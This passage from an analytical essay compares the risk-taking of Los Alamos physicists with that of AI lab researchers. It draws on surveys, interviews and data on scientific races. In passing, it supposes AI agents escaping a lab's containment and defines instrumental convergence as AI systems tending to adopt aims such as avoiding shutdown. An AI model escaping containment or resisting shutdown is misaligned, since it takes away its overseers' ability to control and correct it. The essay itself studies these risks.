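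Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview that Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, and said that Konopinski's work put the question to rest. The interview is quoted by undefined314, a contributor to Physics Forums. The physicists had satisfied themselves on the point before the Trinity test, but Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculations in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test.

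The calculation compares how fast the air heats with how fast it cools. Fusing nitrogen nuclei heat the air, while fast electrons in the hot gas give off radiation, which escapes and cools it. The reaction can spread only if heating outpaces cooling. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed, for example, that every high-energy collision between two nuclei would cause a reaction, and that each reaction would release as much energy as possible. Cooling was still faster at every temperature they considered.

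At around 10 million electronvolts, or roughly 100 billion degrees, energy losses exceeded gains by an uncomfortably small factor of about 1.6. But to ignite the air at that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius. That would require completely fissioning well over a thousand tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a ball of that size, electrons would cool the air further by passing energy to light. The physicists still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

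The popular story that Compton accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the earth comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than about that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In a memoir published three years earlier, Compton had given no odds and had described a stricter condition, a firm conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and gives no probability. Compton may have meant the figure as an illustration, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

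Curiosity did not stop the physicists from checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Teller, who was as eager as anyone to build bigger bombs, raised the concern himself. The physicists could answer the question on paper, which made checking easier. The check took a few people's time and did not delay the test, so it is poor evidence of what the team would have done if safety had required a long wait.

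The team took less care to protect the people who lived near the test site. The army posted radiation monitors and had soldiers ready to evacuate nearby residents, but did not warn them, in order to keep the test secret. Radioactive dust fell on ranches and small towns, and the army evacuated nobody.

### Two deaths in the laboratory

Some of the most reckless experiments came after Japan had announced its surrender. To learn how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, physicists surrounded a core by hand with material that reflected neutrons back into it, stopping just short of the critical point.

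On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, aged 24, went back to the laboratory in the evening to continue such an experiment, although it could have waited until morning. He was alone except for a guard, which broke the safety rules. He was stacking bricks of tungsten carbide around a core when he dropped one onto it and set off a burst of radiation. He knocked the brick away but died 25 days later. The laboratory then required at least two people at every such experiment, two instruments with audible alarms, and a plan agreed beforehand.

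These rules did not prevent Louis Slotin's death. On 21 May 1946 he was showing a colleague how to lower a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over the same core. He had removed the spacers that kept it from closing completely and was holding it open with the blade of a screwdriver. When the screwdriver slipped, Slotin pulled the half-sphere off at once, but he died nine days later. Seven other people in the room received smaller doses of radiation.

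Daghlian may have been impatient for a result, but curiosity doesn't explain Slotin's behaviour, because he had performed the experiment many times and knew what it would show. He seems to have trusted his own skill, much as the managers in Weber and colleagues' review trusted theirs. The idea of igniting the atmosphere was strange and frightening enough that people calculated the risk, but they had got used to the danger from the core.

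After Slotin's accident, the laboratory banned doing such experiments by hand. Its engineers built machines that let operators bring the parts together by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. The new rule did not depend on anyone being careful or less curious, and the physicists could still make their measurements. When a later assembly, Godiva, ran out of control in 1954 and again in 1957, the bursts damaged the equipment but injured nobody.

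## What AI researchers say drives them, and how they judge the danger

Most of the testimony about motives at Los Alamos came long after the work was done. AI researchers are still doing theirs, so interviewers can ask them what they want from it and how dangerous they think it is. Curiosity plays a smaller part in their answers than the shock experiments would lead us to expect. They may be understating it, though, because people who have to defend a dangerous project tend to give reasons that would justify it.

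### What scientists in companies want

Economists usually explain company research by the profits that companies expect from it. *What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) looked at the employees instead. It used a US National Science Foundation survey of people with American doctorates, focusing on 1,707 who did research, development or design in private firms. In 2001 they rated how important seven features of a job were to them, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). In 2003 they reported how many US patent applications had named them as inventors over the previous five years.

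| Feature of the job | Average importance | Link with patent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | 3.75 | More (measured together with independence) |
| Independence | 3.56 | More (measured together with challenge) |
| Salary | 3.49 | More |
| Opportunities for advancement | 3.42 | No clear link |
| Job security | 3.40 | No clear link overall, fewer among researchers |
| Level of responsibility | 3.35 | Fewer |
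| Contribution to society | 3.25 | No clear link |

These links remain after adjusting for differences in field, training, experience and type of firm. Scientists who cared about challenge and independence one standard deviation more than average (about half a point on the scale) had 19% more patent applications. For salary, the figure was 16%. Caring about salary was almost unrelated to caring about challenge, and many company scientists want both, so it would be a mistake to divide them into those who work for money and those who work for interest.

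People who wanted challenge worked slightly longer hours, but the extra hours explained almost none of the difference in patents. Sauermann and Cohen think these people used their time differently, perhaps by choosing harder projects or thinking more intensely, but the survey couldn't show which. The first explanation would matter more for AI labs, because it would mean that a liking for hard problems could lead people to propose more dangerous experiments.

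Among scientists who worked in research rather than development or design, each extra point they gave to the importance of job security went with about 16% fewer patent applications. A lab that hires the most inventive people may therefore get people who care less about protecting their own jobs. But that is a risk to their own careers, and Weber and colleagues found that people who are bold in one area of life are often cautious in another.

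The survey had no question about recognition from other scientists, so we can't use it to judge how much credit matters in companies. Intellectual challenge is only a rough stand-in for curiosity, because people can enjoy a hard puzzle without caring much about the answer. Some respondents may have exaggerated how much they value challenge because it sounds better than wanting money, but this would not easily explain why those who rated challenge highly had more patents.

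### Giving up pay to do science

What people will give up for interesting work is better evidence of how much they value it than what they say about it. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers. Stronger candidates tend to get offers that are better in every way, which hides any trade-off between pay and scientific freedom, so Stern compared offers made to the same person. Employers who gave scientists more freedom to do research offered less money, and Stern concluded that scientists accept lower pay to do science.

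That is an average, and individuals differ a great deal. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed in whether they let their staff publish. Some wanted much more money to give up publishing, a significant share cared little, and a few seemed to regard publishing as a burden. More able scientists wanted more compensation, so a company that insists on secrecy may have trouble hiring the best people. Some scientists wanted to publish to advance science, while others wanted better career prospects and would accept lower pay now in the hope of earning more later.

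The sums in AI are now far larger. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to official records of their earnings. Between 2001 and 2021, top 1% earnings, adjusted for inflation, rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Researchers who left universities for good earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia, and wrote 65% fewer papers. Pay at the very top has since risen much further. Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *How sky-high AI pay warps science* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026), a summary of an article by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier. Sanders and Schneier blame such offers partly on a "myth of lone genius", a belief that would also inflate the credit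 for being first.

Nobody seems to have repeated Stern's test in AI by comparing the job offers that the same researcher received. The move to industry shows that many AI researchers will publish less if the pay is high enough, but not that they care little about science, because the companies also have the computing power for the largest experiments. Stern's biologists had to choose between money and interesting work, but a researcher who joins a frontier lab may get both, so we can't use her salary to measure her curiosity.

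She may not have to give up much credit either. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists. Five years after moving to one of six large technology firms, researchers published about 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track university posts, but their output of highly cited AI papers rose. The six firms include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

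Credit also leads to money. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers who had papers of similar quality rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by about two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. A young researcher who hurries to publish first may therefore want the salary as much as the recognition.

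### What lab researchers told Jasmine Sun

Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who studies the culture of the AI industry, has interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each, and asked them why they were building AI despite the dangers they saw. In 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that most of them expected AI to destroy many jobs within a few years. She also said it is not uncommon for lab researchers to see perhaps a 10% chance that AI will kill everybody.

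The most common reason researchers gave was that AI could end disease, make goods cheap and free people from unpleasant work. Many also believed that somebody would build it anyway, so they might as well take part and try to make it safer. Many wanted a financial stake because they thought people who owned no part of an AI company would have little economic power in future. Sun's friend, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half of her year group had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI labs.

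Researchers who believe that somebody will build advanced AI anyway can accept the danger without denying it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe whoever builds it, and that her own work raises the chance to 10.1%. She will hold herself responsible only for the extra 0.1 percentage points. If she thinks her work makes her lab safer, she will count it as a benefit. This reasoning can be sound for one person, but if everyone at every lab reasons this way, nobody takes responsibility for the original 10%.

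The argument is also a better reason to join a lab than to take risks there. Whether a lab's agents escape depends on its own containment, and a rival's work on similar agents doesn't make that accident inevitable. To justify skipping three weeks of checks, the team would have to argue that the delay itself would do harm, for example by letting a less careful lab get ahead.

Curiosity hardly appears among the motives Sun describes, which counts against the idea that it is a major reason AI researchers accept danger. When Rotblat asked his colleagues at Los Alamos why they had stayed, they most often cited curiosity. If it were as strong a motive at AI labs, some of Sun's researchers should have mentioned it.

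Sun's interviewees may have left out curiosity because of what she asked. A researcher who has just agreed that her work could be disastrous needs a reason that might outweigh the disaster, and curiosity is a poor one. The company scientists in Sauermann and Cohen's survey, who only had to rate the features of a job, put intellectual challenge first and contribution to society last. They worked in different industries more than twenty years earlier, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to give nobler reasons when they have to justify themselves. Sun gave no count of the answers, and some of the people she interviewed were friends or acquaintances.

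Sun did hear a form of curiosity from one influential person in the AI world, who told her he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. She says such indifference to human control is uncommon in the labs. Where it exists, it could affect how much risk a person is willing to take, because that person wants to see the result and also cares less about the people who might be hurt.

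### Hinton on discovery and curiosity

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, was working for Google when he spoke with the philosopher Nick Bostrom after a meeting at the Royal Society in London. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked him why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

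Hinton's remark is better evidence than Oppenheimer's similar one, because a journalist heard it at the time and Hinton had little to gain by it. It also gives some reason to doubt the answers Sun collected. Hinton could have given respectable arguments but said they weren't his real reason, and some of Sun's respondents might say the same if they were as frank.

But "the prospect of discovery" could mean finding something out or being the person who found it, so Hinton may have been describing curiosity, the pursuit of credit, or both. He also thought the danger was remote, since he told Bostrom that he didn't expect anyone to achieve AI before 2070. People may find it much easier to admit to doing research for its own sake when they think its worst consequences are half a century away. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers.

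In a 2025 interview with Fortune, Geoffrey Hinton said that short-term profits drive the owners of AI companies, while researchers work on problems that arouse their curiosity, such as making a computer recognise things in images or generate convincing videos. He said researchers don't start by asking what the future of humanity will be (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*).

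If Hinton is right, curiosity matters most when researchers propose experiments, and profit when executives approve them. The effect he describes differs from the one in the magic-trick experiments, where curious people estimated the odds correctly and gambled anyway. Researchers absorbed in a small technical problem may never estimate the odds. A lab could partly correct this by requiring them to estimate the odds before each experiment.

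Sun's researchers had thought about the future of humanity. Perhaps Hinton was describing an older generation that chose the field when powerful AI seemed remote and there was little money in it. Sun says DeepMind struggled to find investors at first because it had no product or business plan. Luke Nosek eventually backed it, partly because he thought general AI would be wonderful in itself. People who join the field now can get rich, and they can expect strangers to ask them about human extinction.

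Elon Musk, who founded xAI after years of warning about AI, has expressed something close to curiosity. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his remarks from June 2025. He said that AI was coming whether or not he took part, so he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought the outcome would probably be good, but even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." People can want to see a great event without wanting to understand it, but either way they value it apart from any good it does.

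The book, whose writers want to stop the development of superintelligent AI, mentions money and status but puts most of the blame on AI researchers having got used to extreme risks and being too optimistic about their favourite solutions. It describes much of this as guesswork, although its writers have known many of the people who now run the labs. Curiosity is not among its main explanations, even though a story about reckless scientific curiosity would have suited the writers' campaign.

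### How much danger researchers see

How much risk researchers will accept also depends on how likely they think harm is. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers, carried out in June and July 2024. Of the 4,260 respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

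Most of this gap seems to concern the benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when asked to choose the most important harms from a list, both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers and the public therefore differ more about G, the value of going ahead in the earlier calculation, than about which dangers exist.

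O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction, and another 4% mentioned the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI. This question misses any danger that comes second, so the others didn't necessarily think extinction very unlikely. The research group AI Impacts had asked thousands of AI researchers for probabilities, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of them gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could predict the future, and hides how uncertain they are.

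Nearly a quarter of the worries were about people who misuse AI or rely on it too much. Fewer concerned the companies and researchers who make it, such as their profit motive or irresponsibility. The survey had no question about how likely an accident was during a training run or test, so we can learn little from it about the judgement that matters most when a lab decides whether to run a risky experiment. Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do, which suggests that most of them would take harm to outsiders into account, at least in principle.

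The survey also supports Sun's observation about inevitability. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, is inevitable. Those who agreed were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and more likely to name existential risk or AI alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). Researchers can worry about AI and still want it quickly if they think it is coming anyway, because slowing down then seems to give up the benefits without avoiding the danger.

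Other surveys also find researchers who see both great danger and great benefit in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. In a smaller survey of 475 members of an association of AI researchers, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general AI directly.

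Field surveyed 111 experts to find out why they disagree about catastrophic risk. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about it, but 43% thought people generally overstated it. Many knew little about the arguments, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

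Field suggests that unfamiliarity makes people less worried, in which case better information would help. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety. Only 17% of the experts agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The 18 respondents from industry were, on average, the least inclined to agree, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance.

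These surveys are weak evidence about frontier labs. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people and got usable answers from about 4%, of whom 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Field received replies from about 10% of those he contacted. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but we don't know which way this would bias the results. The answers are also old for such a fast-moving field. A researcher who thought in mid-2024 that dangerous AI was far off may well have changed their mind since.

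Some people at the labs give much higher estimates of the danger than the UCL survey might suggest. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. The paper compares this with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The comparison is not quite fair, because Amodei was giving a personal guess about the whole future of AI, not about one project. But leaders who give such figures don't think the danger is negligible, so if they go ahead they must expect very large benefits, or think the danger will be much the same whether or not their lab takes part.

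The authors also suggest that people may state these figures without really imagining what they mean. This fits the experiment in which people uncovered fewer pictures of insects once they had to predict how they would feel. But the explanation is hard to test from outside, and some lab employees have taken their own estimates seriously enough to call publicly for slower development.

### Whether people close to a danger see it better

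The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people closest to a technology are often more uncertain about it than people one step removed. O'Donovan and colleagues cite this to explain why AI researchers hold more varied and doubtful views than the public debate suggests. The idea is plausible. For example, an engineer who has spent months on a containment system knows which tests she skipped and which results she never understood, while her manager sees a summary with a passing result.

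If this holds at AI labs, decision-makers may be more confident than the people who know most. A lab could then lower its risk appetite by letting the engineers who built the containment explain their doubts directly to whoever approves the experiment. The people most involved are not necessarily the most deluded, though critics of the labs sometimes assume they are.

However, the UCL survey doesn't test MacKenzie's idea well. It compares AI researchers with the public, but MacKenzie's engineer and her manager could both count as AI researchers. Uncertainty also doesn't imply caution, since an engineer who doubts her containment may want to start the run to find out whether it holds.

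There is also evidence that familiarity makes people less careful, as it seems to have made Slotin at Los Alamos. *Making Sense of the Death Race* gives an example from medicine. By the 1950s anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, over a hundred times the current rate. The rate then stayed about the same for more than two decades, even though anaesthetists had studied the deaths extensively. A later analysis suggests that they had got used to a rate that was good by the standards of medicine, and saw each death as an unpreventable tragedy.

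The same person could show both effects. An anaesthetist may know better than anyone how little she understands about a particular death, and still regard an occasional death as normal. An AI engineer may likewise doubt that her containment measures will work and start the run anyway, because she had the same doubts about earlier runs and they ended well.

### Whether optimists choose the job

Researchers may also have been optimistic before they entered the field. If many equally able people estimate how dangerous a project is, and their estimates scatter evenly around the truth, those with the lowest estimates will be the most willing to join. The team will then underrate the danger on average, even though neither money nor curiosity has distorted anyone's judgement.

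*Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that something like this happened when the labs began. It says that some people already thought in 2015 that making superintelligent AI safe would be very hard, and that none of them founded OpenAI. Sun describes a similar pressure among Silicon Valley start-ups, where "doomer", a word for people who expect disaster from AI, has become an insult. She worries that this puts young people off careful work. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. That could be because optimists choose those jobs, because the jobs make people optimistic, or because the researchers feel loyal to their employers.

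Worried people also join labs. Sun notes that many frontier lab employees are "doomers", and some take the job because they hope to make AI safer. The labs may therefore attract both unusually hopeful and unusually fearful people. If so, the average opinion of the staff would matter less than which of them choose the experiments.

A lab could learn whether the work changes people's judgement by asking new employees how dangerous they think its experiments are, then asking again a year later. It would also have to ask people who had left, since the most worried may be the first to leave. If estimates of the danger fall over the year, the lab could have newer staff review its experiments. If the estimates were already low on the first day, new recruits would share the same bias, and the lab would need reviewers who had never wanted to work there.

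## What scientists gain by being first

How hard scientists race should depend on how much credit they lose by coming second. Neither team would need to hurry if both got equal credit, but if the winner got all of it, a team that finished three weeks behind could lose the whole reward for years of work. Economists who model scientific races have mostly assumed that the winner gets everything, but they had little evidence of how scientists actually share credit. Hill and Stein measured the split in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules.

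### How a database reveals races

Scientists often abandon a project when somebody else publishes first, and in most fields there is no record of the abandoned work. Structural biology is an exception because journals require researchers to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. Researchers usually upload it around the time they submit the paper. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, typically two to six months later, or for a year if no paper appears.

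Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams uploaded structures of the same protein before the archive had released either one. In these cases neither team could have copied the other, and each would probably have been first if the other had not existed. The winner was the team whose structure the archive released first. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, involving about 5% of the projects.

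In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its experimental data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure a week before Leiden did, and the archive released Irvine's structure two months before Leiden's. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology*, although the Leiden team considered the two structures essentially identical. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39.

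This comparison would be misleading if the winners were simply better scientists. They did have slightly stronger records, which predicted about 6% more citations than if the winners had been picked at random. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

### What second place costs

Winning teams published 88% of their projects, and scooped teams published about 85%. Being scooped had a larger effect on where teams published, cutting the chance of appearing in a top-ten journal from 32% to about 26%. Scooped papers also received 21% fewer citations over five years, so the loser still got about 44% of the pair's citations.

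Journal editors and reviewers seem to cause most of this loss. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped paper received 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% after Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. A few scooped papers reached *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, but 90% of them were already under review when the rival's structure came out.

The time between the two releases also mattered. There was no difference in citations when the archive released both structures within a month of each other, but when the losing team's structure came out about eight months after the winner's, it received about half as many.

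If an AI team loses a race because it spent three weeks checking its containment, its rival finished less than three weeks ahead. In structural biology, teams that lose by so little receive almost as many citations as the winners. But the losing teams partly chose how long to take, so the delay may not explain all of the difference in citations. They could also use the archive's dated records to prove that they had worked independently. An AI lab that announces a result three weeks after its rival may have no such proof, and people may suspect it of copying.

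For the least experienced scientists, losing a race had a larger effect on careers than on single papers. In the five years after a race, scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their later work. For novices, who had been publishing for seven years or less, the loss was 34%, compared with 16% for veterans. Novices on losing teams were also 12% less likely to publish anything else in the life sciences during those years. The estimates for ten years were smaller and imprecise. If AI labs work similarly, the junior engineers who prepare an experiment may have more reason to hurry than the senior people who approve it.

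Well-known labs lose less by coming second. When two competing labs had similar reputations, the winner received about 55% of the citations. A well-known lab that beat a little-known one received 65%, but a little-known lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%. The structures were of similar quality, so better work doesn't seem to explain the difference.

Findings about being scooped in structural biology may not apply to AI. Hill and Stein think that being scooped may hurt scientists more in structural biology than in economics, because each protein has one right answer and a second paper adds little. But they note that a second experiment has some value as confirmation, which matters less in pure mathematics. An AI lab that comes second in proving a theorem may therefore lose more credit than a structural biologist would, though a lab that comes second in training a more capable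 model can still sell that model.

### What scientists believe it costs

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The biologists estimated how likely they were to be scooped before publication and what would happen if a rival's paper then appeared in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with the data for the whole archive and for the cases most like the imagined one.

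| | Scientists' estimate | Whole archive | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that a scooped project is published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the share of citations lost gives a rough measure of the threat. The biologists expected a 27% chance of losing 59% of their citations, which is an average loss of about 16%. The actual figure was about 0.6% in the whole archive and 1.1% in the most similar cases, so they overestimated the threat by a factor of at least fourteen.

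Scientists have to decide how fast to work before they know whether they have a rival, so how much they hurry depends on the loss they expect from being beaten, even if the real loss is small. In the earlier calculation, a team that overestimates the premium also overestimates G, the value of starting now. Better information can correct that mistake, but the volunteers in the magic-trick experiment already knew the odds, and their curiosity still made them want the answer.

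Correcting scientists' exaggerated fear of being scooped wouldn't require anyone to give up a real reward or enforce a rule, and scientists would still have some reason to come first. Hill and Stein hope that their figures will calm people's fears. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill says of researchers, "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". But the survey didn't test whether scientists slow down once they know the figures.

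Their fears may be less exaggerated than the table suggests. The archive shows only rivals who solved nearly the same protein, but a biologist may also feel scooped by a paper with a similar idea. The 3% covers only the period after a team has uploaded its structure. In one comparison, Hill and Stein identified 1,778 cases in which a team was beaten after collecting its data but before uploading, and 979 in which it was beaten after uploading. A team still deciding whether to do more checks faces the earlier risk too. The citation gap was wider in the earlier cases, at 28%, even though the losing teams spent longer on their projects and often broadened them.

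The risk was also measured among scientists who were already hurrying, so a team that slowed down alone would probably be scooped more than 3% of the time. If every team learned the figures and slowed down equally, their chances of being first would stay about the same. Publishing such figures for the whole field would therefore be better than reassuring one lab privately.

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI researchers gain by being first. A lab could ask its researchers what they expect to lose if a rival announces a result first, and then track what happens to people who come second. If the researchers underestimated the loss, though, telling them so would make them hurry more.

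### What credit buys at an AI lab

Credit leads to better university jobs for a structural biologist, and for an AI researcher it can also lead to a very large salary or a company of her own. Early in a career, acceptance at a leading conference helps researchers move to large technology firms, as noted earlier. At the top, researchers become known for the results they helped produce. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes Noam Shazeer, who left Google DeepMind for OpenAI that June, as a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. It describes John Jumper, who left for Anthropic the same week, as the Nobel laureate behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

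Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, Character.AI. We can't treat this as the price of one famous paper, because the deal brought in other people and Shazeer had a lot of other experience. But researchers who change employers keep the reputation they earned from a named result. PYMNTS's *End of an Era at Google DeepMind Hints at New Future* describes how the last Transformer author still at Google left to start a company.

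Large teams share this credit unevenly. The AlphaFold2 paper had 29 named authors, but only Jumper and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, shared in the Nobel Prize. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the 29 have since left DeepMind. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, also left and started a company that investors value at $5.1 billion. A researcher who sees what happened to Jumper and Silver may reasonably think that being one of many authors is worth much less than being the person known for the result.

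Credit can also give researchers a say in how a lab behaves. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other leading companies has challenged executives and shaped policy. Companies would struggle to replace these people, so a famous researcher can insist on three more weeks of checks at less risk to her career than a new employee could. The pursuit of credit may therefore sometimes make a lab more careful.

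Companies benefit from scientific reputation too. Nolan notes that relatively few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models, and that their work affects how well a lab can recruit others. So a lab may want to be first to a result even if no customer will pay for it.

### When the company controls publication

Academic scientists normally publish when they are ready, but at a frontier lab the employer may decide when work is published. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. Nolan writes that the changes made it harder to publish work that could reveal weaknesses in products. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told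 the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff with legally binding restrictions on what they may say. Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

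An embargo on publication could make researchers hurry less or more. A researcher whose paper must wait six months gains less from finishing it three weeks early, so she has less reason to skip checks. But a rival may publish first during those six months, and in structural biology, the team that published second got a smaller share of the credit the later it published. She may therefore hurry so that the six months start sooner.

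DeepMind's experience suggests that researchers dislike these limits on publication, but it doesn't show how much they value publishing. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks research and engineering staff, found that DeepMind hired about twelve of these staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. Current and former employees also mentioned large cash offers, shares in rivals that were about to go public, low morale, and pressure to build products. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI hired 60% of those who left in the last year. These companies also keep trade secrets, so most of the people who left probably weren't mainly seeking freedom to publish.

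Companies' share of papers at AI conferences was already falling before DeepMind changed its rules. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that the share of papers acknowledging company funding at ten conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Company-funded papers were still more likely than others to be highly cited, and Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies need conferences less than they used to for getting attention.

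If a lab announces its results on its own website, journalists and the public, rather than journal editors, decide how much attention the second team gets. They may be less interested in a second announcement than the editors of a specialist journal would be. Hill and Stein found that scooped structural biologists received less news coverage as well as fewer citations. The advantage of being first could therefore be larger for an AI lab that wants headlines than for a scientist who wants citations.

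Much of this public credit now goes to the company. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mills (2026) reported the company's statement that its AI had solved the problem, and the headline, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, credited OpenAI. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Few readers are likely to associate any of those papers with a particular employee.

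Individual credit still matters, however. The dispute over Navier–Stokes was partly about authorship. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that an OpenAI researcher proposed leaving Buckmaster's collaborator off a possible paper because the collaborator worked at Anthropic, though the two sides' accounts differ, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). Researchers can also impress other labs without publishing, because colleagues who change jobs know who did the work. Limits on publication may therefore reduce what the public learns about a discovery more than they reduce researchers' desire to make it first.

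### The case for rewarding the first

Without extra credit for being first, scientists would probably make discoveries more slowly and publish them later. Charles Darwin had worked on his theory of evolution for about twenty years when he learned that Alfred Russel Wallace had developed nearly the same theory. Darwin then quickly published *On the Origin of Species*. In structural biology, teams in the most competitive races uploaded their structures about two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority proteins, according to Kellogg Insight. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Race to the Bottom* that the teams in those races also produced lower-quality work.

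Earlier publication helps other scientists, including those who lose the race to publish. Teams that were beaten before they finished were more likely to use a technique that solves a new structure with the help of a similar one, which suggests they learned from the winner's work.

The premium on being first comes with secrecy about unfinished work, and this secrecy is strong in structural biology. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never shared findings before a journal published them. The Protein Data Bank spent years trying to persuade researchers to share their structures, even offering prize drawings, but most journals did not require sharing until the early 1990s.

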